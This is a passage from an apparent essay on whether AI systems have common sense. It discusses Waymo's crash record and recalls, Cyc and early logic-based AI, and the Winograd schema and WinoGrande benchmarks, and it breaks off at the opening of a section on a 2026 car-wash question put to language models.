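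A second network, a vision-language model, handles scenes that call for general knowledge. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for instance, this network can signal that the car should turn round or take another route, even if there is room to drive past. It is too slow to steer the car, so it only supplies hints. A third network takes the output of the other two, predicts what other road users will do, and proposes paths for the car. A separate validation layer then checks each path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it.

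The cars also carry detailed maps, which Waymo treats as another input alongside the sensors and compares to memory. Because the maps already show the permanent road layout, the onboard computer can focus on whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

A Waymo car's software explicitly represents objects and the road layout, and it includes a check against traffic law. The car is therefore not an example of skill without explicit world knowledge, and it has more of that knowledge than Browning's highway network contained. Waymo found that such representations helped, which counts against Brooks's version of the argument, at least for cars in city traffic.

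But Waymo's software learns much of how traffic behaves from data. For example, nobody wrote a rule for how a cyclist moves when a parked car blocks the bike lane. Waymo used to have a separate module for each job, such as detecting pedestrians or a light turning green. It now uses fewer and larger networks, so that the data, rather than "brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. This is close to Browning's idea and a real change from Uber's software, in which engineers wrote the rules that assigned a goal to each kind of object.

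It is harder to establish how much of the good driving comes from the learned part. Both of Waymo's descriptions are general accounts of its own product, and neither includes results with the map or the validation layer switched off. Waymo's terminology is also confusing, because it calls the whole set of networks a "world model" but uses the name "Waymo World Model" for a program that generates artificial camera and lidar data for simulated driving (Waymo, 2026). In the sense relevant here, the car's world model consists of the objects and road layout it represents, and its predictions of how the objects will move.

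### The crash record

The best outside evidence of how well the cars drive comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because their crashes are reported differently. Until 2025, the companies had to report almost any contact, while people don't report about half of their crashes to the police.

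In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of each crash between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Counting "maybe" as yes, 159 of the 736 crashes met this standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no driver. They then compared Waymo's rate of such crashes with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same urban areas and years. They left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use, and compared only Waymo because other companies had not published the necessary mileage.

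| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
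| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent. The Austin figure means little, because it rests on two crashes. The mix of cities hardly matters to the overall figure. Waymo did a much larger share of its driving in San Francisco than the human drivers did, and human crash rates are lower there. But at the human rate for each city, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes, so its 64 are still 67% fewer.

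Other differences between the two groups are harder to correct for. The human figures for San Francisco include Oakland and other places outside the area where Waymo drove. Drivers in Arizona must report damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which probably inflates the human rate in Phoenix. Nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people in them to hurt. Judging what a reasonable person would report is also subjective. I doubt that these problems together could explain a gap of two-thirds, especially since earlier studies using other methods found similar gaps.

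The study is much less informative about rarer kinds of crash. Waymo's cars had three reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% higher than that of human drivers. But the margin of error runs from 62% lower to more than three times as high, so we can't tell whether the cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers around cyclists. There was only one such crash with a pedestrian, which is also too few for a useful comparison. Nobody died in a crash with a driverless Waymo during the study, but human drivers would have been involved in only about one fatal crash over the same distance.

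In September 2026 Waymo reported 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. It reported 93% fewer injury-causing crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists. *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026) reports that the company's researchers adjusted the comparison for type of vehicle, type of road and location. The overall results agree with the IIHS study. The figure for cyclists has no such independent support, though it comes from over five times as many miles as that study covered and counts only crashes with injuries.

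A low crash rate says less about understanding than it may seem to. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, notes that human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". The woman in the driver's seat of the Uber car understood what a pedestrian was far better than the car did, but she was looking at her phone. A car that never gets drunk or tired can crash less often than the average driver while understanding less than any human driver. The researchers say they compared Waymo with how people actually drive, not with how well a person could drive.

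The figures show that Waymo's cars can drive safely in ordinary city traffic without everything an adult knows about the everyday world. This refutes the version of the objection that says safe driving requires all of that knowledge.

### The school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has put out its stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the side. From September 2025, Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta were driving past such buses, often after slowing or stopping. One car went past while a student was still in the road, according to a letter from the Austin school district that NPR (2025) quoted.

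The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, opened an investigation in October. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and gave its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. That design had not led to this behaviour until a software release on 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped for a bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way.

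The software identified the school bus and began to respond correctly, then misjudged what the bus would do. Browning's account leads us to expect a different kind of mistake, in which the software lumps the bus in with something else. Stopping for a school bus and not holding one up are both sensible rules, but a person who knows why the stop arm is out also knows that the second rule doesn't apply yet, because the bus is waiting for children. The critics' phrase "a connected understanding" describes what was missing fairly well.

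But Waymo says the same fleet followed both rules before August without this conflict. So the failure is weak evidence that such a system could never keep the two rules apart.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, suggests a more general explanation. He would expect end-to-end learning to struggle in rare situations that have their own rules. For example, a stop sign on a bus or in a crossing guard's hand means something different from one on a post. This matches the weakness Browning admits. Koopman says he isn't identifying the cause of these incidents, and the recall report points to a different cause for the first one.

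Waymo sent its correction to the cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation, but that the school district had counted five more incidents in November. Those five are weak evidence that the correction failed, because some cars had not yet received it.

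The later violations are stronger evidence. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that in early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the district had counted 24 in total.

### The morning of 12 January

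The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of those violations, which happened differently from the ones in the recall report.

At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

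The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Novi, Michigan, who advises driverless cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the assistant replied, another car overtook the Waymo car and passed the bus. The assistant then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

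Until it received an answer, the driverless car had behaved better than any of the drivers who went past it. It had also sent the right question, because whether it could go depended on whether the signals were active. A human gave the false answer, so a driverless car passing a school bus is not always proof that the software did not understand school buses.

The software may still be at fault, though. The bus was in front of the car with its lights flashing, and the car drove past it because of a one-word answer from someone in Michigan. If a passenger told a human driver that the lights were off, the driver would see that they were on and stay stopped. The NTSB has not yet explained why the software needed a person's answer, or whether it could have overruled that answer.

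Chen and colleagues' advice to specify which system we mean is useful here, because the system that passed this bus was a car together with a remote assistant. Waymo's safety record also belongs to cars and people together, since the cars in the IIHS study could call on people for help. If we attribute the low crash rate to "the car", we should attribute the wrong answer to it too.

### Did the correction work?

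NHTSA announced on 9 November 2026 that it was examining whether the recall had fixed the problem, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and will also look for the causes of the later incidents, so NHTSA has not yet found that the update failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, so the cars probably met fewer school buses during that period.

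People also pass school buses illegally, so the number of violations alone doesn't show that Waymo's cars were worse. Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers. A calculation from other figures also suggests they were worse. Cameras on Austin's school buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and people drive about 9.4 billion miles a year on the area's roads, excluding freeways, which works out to about 0.74 passes per million miles.

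At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had to drive about 32 million miles in Austin to reach 24 violations. They reached that number in roughly five months, when, according to NHTSA, Waymo's whole fleet was driving about two million miles a week. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because the human mileage covers a larger area than the school district. But even if the true human rate were three times as high, Waymo would have needed to do a quarter of all its driving in Austin to match it, which seems unlikely for one of its newer cities.

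None of this shows up in the crash figures. Waymo said in its recall report that it knew of no collision caused by this behaviour. A company could accurately report an excellent injury rate and a poor record around school buses in the same year.

### Floodwater and roadworks

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reported that the flood washed the car into Salado Creek. In May Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they might slow for a flooded lane without stopping. Turnbull mentions passengers in Atlanta who reported being stranded when a Waymo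 drove into floodwater.

Here too the software labeled the hazard correctly, registering both the water and the possibility that the car could not get through it. Slowing down is a good response to a puddle or a wet surface, but not to moving water of unknown depth, which can carry a car away at any speed. This case is much closer to what Browning's account predicts, since the software treated a rare hazard like a common one. Some people drown after making the same mistake.

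As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and added weather restrictions to keep its cars off fast roads when flooding is likely. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't teach the cars anything about water. Waymo said it was still working on a final remedy.

A third recall followed in June. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that might enter a closed construction zone and keep driving at speed. The notice does not explain why they might do this. The cars may have relied too much on what the road is normally like, which would be a natural weakness in a system that relies on a stored map. Waymo again restricted where its cars could drive while it worked on the software.

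### Does the car understand the road?

On an ability-based account, the answer depends on which situations we think a driver should be able to handle. Waymo's cars can handle everyday city traffic, and crash evidence suggests they do so better than the average driver. If a driver must also handle school buses, floods and closed roads, the cars were unreliable when the recalls began, and there is little evidence that they have improved. Browning would accept this mixed verdict, since he thinks machine understanding grows piece by piece as a system acquires more skills.

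A critic may object that crash rates are the wrong measure, and I think this is correct. The common-sense objection has always been about unusual scenes, which are so rare that a car could fail in nearly all of them and still have a good average. A count of how often the cars handle a stopped school bus correctly would be a better test of the objection than another hundred million miles of ordinary traffic.

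The ability-based account also has to cover the five human drivers who passed the same bus on East Oltorf Street. Few of us would conclude that they don't understand school buses. We assume that they weren't looking or were in a hurry, and that they could tell us what a stop arm is for. To treat the car differently, we need evidence, beyond the mistake itself, of what caused it.

A model-based account does better here, because the recall report supplies such evidence. By Waymo's description, the cars contain a world model, with objects, a road layout and predictions, and it is richer than the one in Uber's car. The school bus failure came from the model's wrong prediction about what a stopped bus would do next. In the flood, the car detected the danger but responded too weakly. In both cases the car handled the traffic part of the scene and failed where traffic meets something else, such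 as children getting on a bus or the force of moving water. This supports the critics' claim that the car's grasp of the world is poorly connected. It gives less support to the idea that training can't supply the connections. Waymo is trying to supply them by adding a network with Gemini's general knowledge.

Waymo's record supports the part of the skill reply that Browning's argument most depends on. A system can learn which features of ordinary traffic matter and act on them more safely than people do, without an adult's general knowledge of the world. But Waymo supplemented learned skill with maps, explicit representations of objects and a check on traffic law, and it added a model with general knowledge for the rare scenes where Browning had expected a skilled network to struggle.

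## Cyc and the Winograd schemas: common sense written by hand and learned from text

The general knowledge in a Waymo car comes from a network that learned it from data. Early AI researchers expected to supply such knowledge by hand, writing down what everyone knows in sentences a program could reason with. Some of them later helped design a test of whether machines had common sense, and the systems that beat it were networks built without those handwritten sentences.

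### McCarthy's advice taker

McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense*, presented in December 1958 and usually dated to 1959, proposed a program called the advice taker. Users would tell it facts in a logical language, and it would deduce further sentences from them. Some of these would be commands, which the program would then carry out. McCarthy counted a program as having common sense if it could work out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it knew.

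His example was a trip to the airport. The program is told that a man is sitting at his desk at home, that his car is also at home, that his home and the airport are in the same county, and that people can walk around a home and drive around a county. It deduces that he should walk to the car and drive to the airport. Anyone could change what such a program did by telling it something new, without rewriting it.

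In the discussion after the talk, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked whether calling a taxi might be cheaper. McCarthy had picked the relevant facts for the airport example himself, and Bar-Hillel also asked how a machine with millions of facts in its memory would pick out the few it needed.

### The frame problem

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty in 1969 and named it the frame problem. Suppose a robot carries a cup of coffee from the kitchen to a desk. Its programmers have given it the rule that an object it carries to a place is then at that place. It can deduce from this rule that the cup is on the desk, but not that the kitchen door is still open or that the desk is still brown, because it has no rule that carrying a cup doesn't change doors or colours.

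If the robot can do 100 things and keeps track of 1,000 properties, the programmers would need up to 100,000 rules to cover each case, and nearly all of them would state that an action leaves a property unchanged. A better method is to assume that a property stays the same unless something changes it. In 1991 the logician Raymond Reiter showed how to do this with one rule per property, which lists everything that can change it. That reduces the 100,000 rules to about 1,000.

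This only works if the lists are right. Carrying the cup also moves the coffee but not the saucer, and the coffee cools on the way. Uber's software relied on a crude assumption of the same kind, that an unidentified object would stay where it was, but Elaine Herzberg was moving.

Philosophers often use "frame problem" for the wider difficulty in Bar-Hillel's second question, which Reiter's method doesn't solve. Before setting off, the robot should consider how full the cup is, but it should ignore the cup's colour unless everyone in the office has their own cup. It can't check every fact it has stored for relevance, because that would take far too long.

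### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this difficulty came from a mistaken idea of what common sense is. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people notice what is relevant because they have bodies, purposes and long practice in getting around the world, not because they search a store of facts.

Chairs were one of his examples. A description such as "four legs, a seat and a back" leaves out beanbags and dentists' chairs. Something is a chair because of how people use it, which depends on how their bodies bend and tire, and on tables, meals, offices and much else. People know how to sit down without a list of such facts. Anyone writing the list would also need rules for when each fact applies, and further rules for applying those rules.

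The regress is a good argument that stated rules aren't enough. At some point, something has to respond to the situation without consulting another rule. But that could be a trained network rather than a human body. So Dreyfus's argument is much stronger against McCarthy's plan than against AI in general, and his own account of common sense is close to the skill reply. He later accepted that neural networks avoid the regress, though he doubted they would generalise as people do without human needs and a humanlike body.

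### How Cyc works

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought the way to give a machine common sense was to write it down, and that the only difficulty was the amount of work. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) complained that large programs took too much labour to build and broke down on problems their builders had not foreseen. They proposed a large store of common-sense knowledge as the remedy. Lenat had begun the project, Cyc, in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and it became a company, Cycorp, ten years later.

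An assertion in Cyc is a statement in a logical language. Lenat (1995) gives some examples in plain English: nobody eats while asleep; a person's nose is usually visible, but their heart is not; and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. People rarely write such things down because readers already know them.

Cyc's staff therefore looked for places where a writer relies on the reader to know something. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the sentence "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." A reader knows that the wet head is the horse's, and that if "head" were changed to "roof", the wet roof would be the barn's. A member of staff would extract the facts that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then make them as general as possible, for example "animals have heads".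 They would add that a thing with a head normally has only one, and that two horses don't share one.

Lenat and Marcus also show how Cyc draws an inference. A person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the person is smiling. Cyc needs about six rules, including these:

- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- People love their children.
- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
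- When someone you love accomplishes something significant and you find out, you are happy.
- When something makes you happy, you smile.

In Cyc's notation, the second rule is roughly (∀x)(∀y)((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)), meaning that whenever x is a person and y is x's child, x loves y. The program starts by assuming that the person is not smiling. It then combines the statements two at a time until, after several steps, it reaches a contradiction and rejects the assumption. The steps also explain the answer, and a user can check each one.

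Each rule is true only by default. If the girl's first step takes her towards an open stairwell, these rules still lead to a smile, unless someone has also written a rule about danger. Cyc can handle such exceptions, but only after a person has thought of them. It collects the arguments for and against each answer and prefers the more specific ones. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but in Lenat and Marcus's example most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque, so Cyc concludes that Fred from Vitoria probably speaks Basque.

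### What Cyc cost and what it achieved

In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take at least 250,000 rules and at least 1,000 person-years of work, probably 2,000. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. So Lenat's higher estimate of the work was about right, but his estimate of the number of rules was about a hundred times too low.

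The number would have been far higher without general rules. Cyc would have needed about 100 million statements, such as "no moose is a mouse", to tell apart 10,000 kinds of living things pair by pair. Its staff instead gave it the standard biological classification and a single rule that two groups do not overlap unless one contains the other.

Speed was a harder problem. A general method for drawing conclusions from so many statements is extremely slow, so the staff wrote more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each of which handles one kind of problem quickly. One answers questions that involve chains of locations, such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Lenat admits in a footnote that the general method had timed out on over a million queries in a row, and that the company had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier. The staff also sorted the assertions into about 10,000 contexts,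 so that Cyc can name several Jedi in the context of *Star Wars* and none in the real world.

These are partial answers to Bar-Hillel's question about how a machine finds the facts it needs, but people did much of the finding. When Cyc was too slow at a new job, the staff asked human experts how they avoided laborious reasoning, and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer.

Lenat and Marcus describe a medical use of Cyc, in a project by Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic for the US National Library of Medicine. The project started from statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases, many of which were due to chance. For each link, Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain it, such as a mutation that affects a protein, which affects a reaction, which ten steps later weakens the bones. Such a chain also predicts other things, such as slightly raised vitamin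 D, which researchers could look up in the patients' records. This is a good use for explicit knowledge, because a doctor needs to see the steps. Lenat and Marcus don't report how often the explanations turned out to be right.

Opinions of the project differ widely. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called it "the most notorious failure in the history of AI", according to *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016). Liu also judges it a failure. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which favours explicit reasoning, calls its reception outside the company lukewarm and suggests that this may be because Cyc was a closed system. Marcus, in the obituary *Doug Lenat 1950 2023*, credits Lenat as the first to try really hard to make AI based on explicit statements work.

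The fairest way to judge Cyc is by Lenat's own prediction that it would begin to learn by itself, by reading and running experiments, once people had entered enough facts. Liu reports that this never happened, although Lenat repeatedly forecast that it was close. So Cyc failed as a route to general common sense. Dreyfus would have expected this, but the failure doesn't prove that he was right about the reason. Cyc could represent much of what he thought nobody could write down, but it had no way to get the rest unless people wrote that down too.

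### Lenat and Marcus's proposal

Lenat and Marcus admit that by 2023 language models could talk about almost anything while Cyc could not, and that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough. But they argue that understanding is mostly a matter of knowledge, reasoning and world models, and that language models understand too little about how the world works. They report that ChatGPT told them Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play.

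Lenat and Marcus propose combining the two. Cyc could check a language model's statements, supply the reasoning behind its answers, and generate millions or billions of common-sense statements for training future models. Language models could translate English into Cyc's logical language, which would make assertions faster to write. When GPT-3 was given a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, it mistranslated the date as the thing that touched the object. Lenat and Marcus thought Cyc might be able to repair such output, but they report no test of a combined system.

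One of their arguments is that much common sense never appears in text because it is too obvious to mention. Nobody writes that people believe cats can breathe, so a model trained on text may not learn it. ChatGPT gave a wrong answer to a question about whether Vladimir Putin believes this. But text can contain evidence of a fact that nobody states. People write about cats that are short of breath and about worried owners who take them to the vet. Researchers can test how much a network learns from such evidence.

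### The Winograd schemas

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test based on pronouns much like the one in the sentence about the wet horse. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." If the last two words are "advocated violence" instead, "they" means the demonstrators. The best-known pair is Levesque's own:

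- "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large."
- "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small."

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second, though the grammar is the same in both. A reader can tell which is meant by knowing that a thing won't fit into a container if the thing is too big or the container is too small.

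In the test, an examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what the pronoun refers to. Guessing gets 50% right. So does any method that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearest noun, because it gives the same answer for both sentences in a pair and that answer is right for only one of them.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) lists the other rules. The changed word must make sense with both nouns. For example, a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic" is too easy, since pills can't be pregnant. The pair about the horse and the barn breaks this rule, because barns don't have heads. The changed word must also not appear often near the right answer in text. This excludes a sentence about a racecar that passes a school bus because it was going "fast", and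 would also exclude Mitchell's sentence about the sports car and the mail truck.

Good pairs were hard to write. Davis wrote most of them in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour. The collection grew to 285 sentences, and researchers usually report results on the first 273. People get over 90% right in most studies.

In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who writes on minds and machines, warned Davis in an email that engineers would find "clever tricks" for the test's narrow problem without addressing the problem of understanding. Others suggested that systems should have to explain their answers, but the organisers decided against this because they had no clear way to mark the explanations.

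### From guessing to 90%

The test was run as a contest only once, at an AI conference in 2016. Six systems took a preliminary round of 60 pronoun problems, most from books and newspapers, and the best got 58%. Most entrants used hand-written knowledge, but only the facts needed for the published examples, so they did no better than chance on new ones. By 2019, language models had come close to human scores. The table gives the main historical results.

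| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best contest entry | 60 pronoun problems | 58% |
| 2018 | Hand-written rules and web searches | 273 Winograd sentences | 57% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronouns | 273 Winograd sentences | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande | 273 Winograd sentences | 90.1% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande | WinoGrande | 79.1% |
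| 2020 | GPT-3, with few or no practice examples | 273 Winograd sentences | 88.3% |
| 2021 | UNICORN, trained on WinoGrande and other tests | WinoGrande | 91% |

RoBERTa is an improved version of BERT, the model that had relied on the word "not" in the test about arguments. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that models were relying on similar cues in the Winograd schemas, so they built a larger and harder test, *WinoGrande*.

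For WinoGrande, researchers paid people online to write pairs of sentences and others to check them, which left 53,000 usable questions. They then removed questions that a simple program could answer from hidden patterns. To find these, they used a version of RoBERTa to turn each question into a list of numbers, and trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of the lists. A question became a candidate for removal if more than about three-quarters of the classifiers that had not trained on it got it right. The researchers removed up to 500 candidates at a time and repeated the process until few were left.

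In one pair they removed, William could climb only beginners' walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak in one version and very strong in the other. A system can match the negative word with the negative half of the sentence without any knowledge of climbing. In a pair they kept, Robert woke at nine and Samuel woke at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school in one version and more in the other.

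About 12,000 questions survived the filter. People got 94% of the test questions right. RoBERTa got 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions, including many that the filter had rejected. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it only on the 9,248 surviving training questions, it did no better than chance. With 10,234 questions from the larger set, it reached 75%. So RoBERTa seems to have needed the easier questions to learn the task at all, but it could then answer many questions from which the filter had removed the patterns, which is some evidence that it had learned more than those patterns.

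### How much of the score was due to shortcuts?

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, argued that most of the apparent progress was not in common sense. They first gave RoBERTa a point only if it answered both sentences of a pair correctly, which lowered its score on the original test from 89.7% to 79.4%.

That drop is less damaging than it looks, because guessing gets only 25% of pairs right. The two scores also imply that when RoBERTa failed on a pair, it got one sentence right and the other wrong, which means it gave the same answer to both and ignored the changed word. This happened in about a fifth of the pairs. In the other four-fifths it changed its answer correctly, and no cue elsewhere in the sentence could have caused that change.

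A cue in the changed word could have raised the score for pairs, as "repaired" suggests a roof more than a tree. Other researchers had already found 37 sentences of this kind among the 273. But when Elazar and colleagues left these out, the score for pairs was almost the same, at 79.1%.

They also deleted the two nouns from each sentence, which left fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and had RoBERTa choose between "trophy" and "suitcase". It still got 61% of the sentences right. They take this as a sign of hidden cues, because they expected that people couldn't answer. In this example, though, a person could make a good guess, since people put things into suitcases. Some of that 61% may reflect the kind of knowledge the test was meant to measure.

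Elazar and colleagues' best evidence was that models with no special training on such questions did no better than chance under the stricter scoring. They concluded that the trained models had learned the task from tens of thousands of practice questions, and had not picked up common sense from ordinary text. That conclusion was reasonable for BERT and RoBERTa, but it is harder to apply to GPT-3, which scored 88.3% with little or no practice, although its training text included some of the test questions.

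### "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge"

Vid Kocijan, Davis, Marcus, Thomas Lukasiewicz and Leora Morgenstern accept that machines had beaten the test. Davis and Morgenstern had helped to create it, and Kocijan had built the first system to do much better than chance. The five conclude that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, as its designers had intended, but did not measure common sense.

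They blame two assumptions. One was that a system that could resolve these pronouns would have common sense in general. The other was that a machine must use common sense for the task because people do. They now think a large collection of short, similar questions can probably never be an adequate test, because developers can always train a system on more questions of the same type.

They use the trophy example again to explain what is missing. The same facts about what fits into what apply to reading a sentence, loading a van or pouring milk into a bottle, but a system may be able to use them only for pronouns. Kocijan and colleagues also report that systems which chose the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation from a list. This was good evidence that the models of the time weren't using the relevant fact, because anyone who used it to answer should recognise it when they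 see it.

Researchers still use WinoGrande to compare open models, and *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) is a recent translation. But the test can't do much to separate strong systems, because one had already reached 91% in 2021 and people get 94%. There are also problems with using it on weaker systems. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reworded the WinoGrande sentences so that the missing noun came at the end, and every model tested did worse. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 78% to 70%. Memorised questions explained little of the WinoGrande scores. But the rewording also changed how the answers were scored, so the new wording may not be the only cause of the drop.

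### Is written-down knowledge unnecessary?

Defenders of learned systems can say that the test settled one argument, because researchers who believed in explicit world knowledge chose the task and systems without it succeeded. Systems that relied on written facts were tested in 2016 and did poorly.

A later experiment, which Kocijan and colleagues describe, helps to explain why. In 2019 Arpit Sharma wrote a program that solved 84% of the sentences when a person translated them into logic and supplied the background facts. When another program did the translation, Sharma's program solved fewer than half. So reasoning from explicit facts worked quite well once somebody had translated the sentence and found the right facts. McCarthy's airport example had depended on the same kind of help.

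The defenders are therefore right that a system can do this task without a store of written facts, but the task may still require knowledge of the world. A network may hold the fact about trophies and suitcases in its weights as a distributed representation, and a test score can't show whether it does. The result counts against Lenat's view of how to build a system with common sense, but has much less bearing on Marcus and Davis's view of what such a system must know.

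### When is it fair to change the test?

The critics answered that the test was weaker than they had thought. An obvious objection is that they had said the task required common sense, and changed their minds only after a machine did it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described a pattern in AI research in which people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Others call this the AI effect, and it also happened with chess and speech recognition.

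But a test can turn out to be bad, and critics must be free to say so. One sign of a fair objection is that someone made it before the result was known, as Hofstadter did in an email he sent eight years before any system did well. Another is evidence that doesn't depend on the machine having passed. Researchers tested whether BERT was relying on the word "not" by removing that cue. The score collapsed, but if it had held up, their objection would have been wrong.

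Kocijan and colleagues do well on both counts for the original test but are less convincing about WinoGrande. They rightly point out that some of its sentences are flawed, including one in which a man diagnosed with anxiety has "terrible nerves". But they offer little evidence about UNICORN itself when they write that it reached 91% "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". If we treat every pass as proof only that the test was too easy, no test can provide evidence that a machine has common sense.

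If poor results in 2016 made it more likely that machines lacked common sense, then good results in 2019 must have made it less likely, if only slightly. A critic can reply that the test was a poor measure, but then the 2016 results are weak evidence too. *The Benchmarking Epistemology (2025)* argues that the more abstract a conclusion is, the more support it needs beyond the score. A score of 90% is good evidence that a system can resolve pronouns of this type, but to infer common sense from that ability, we need some reason to think that the two occur together.

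In people, doing well on the Winograd schema test goes with having common sense, which is why the test looked so good in 2010. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) checked whether the same is true of machines. They gave 23 open language models WinoGrande and three other common-sense tests, along with repaired versions of all four. They also gave the models eight tasks that rely on unstated knowledge, and asked whether the test scores predicted the results better than a model's size and general ability did.

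The scores consistently helped predict how well a model would do on two of the tasks, one about characters with false beliefs and one about whether a series of physical events makes sense. They were poor at predicting how well a model would recognise sarcasm, and mixed on several other tasks. The repaired tests predicted no better than the originals. Some of the tasks had fewer than a hundred questions, and the study provides little evidence about the strongest models of 2026 because it included none of them. But it supports the critics on the main point, because it gives a reason to distrust the tests that doesn't depend on which systems passed them.

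Kocijan and colleagues also suggest next testing whether a system can read a long document and answer open questions about it in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Naming these tests in advance makes it harder for critics to dismiss a system that succeeds, but Kocijan and colleagues do not say how well it would have to do.

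## The car wash question of 2026: knowledge a model has but does not use

Kocijan and colleagues suspected that a system might use a fact about trophies and suitcases to interpret a pronoun, but for nothing else. In February 2026 many people began to suspect something similar of much newer language models, because of a question about washing a car. It began "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away" and ended "Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the question came from a Mastodon user who had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, all of which recommended walking.

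### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

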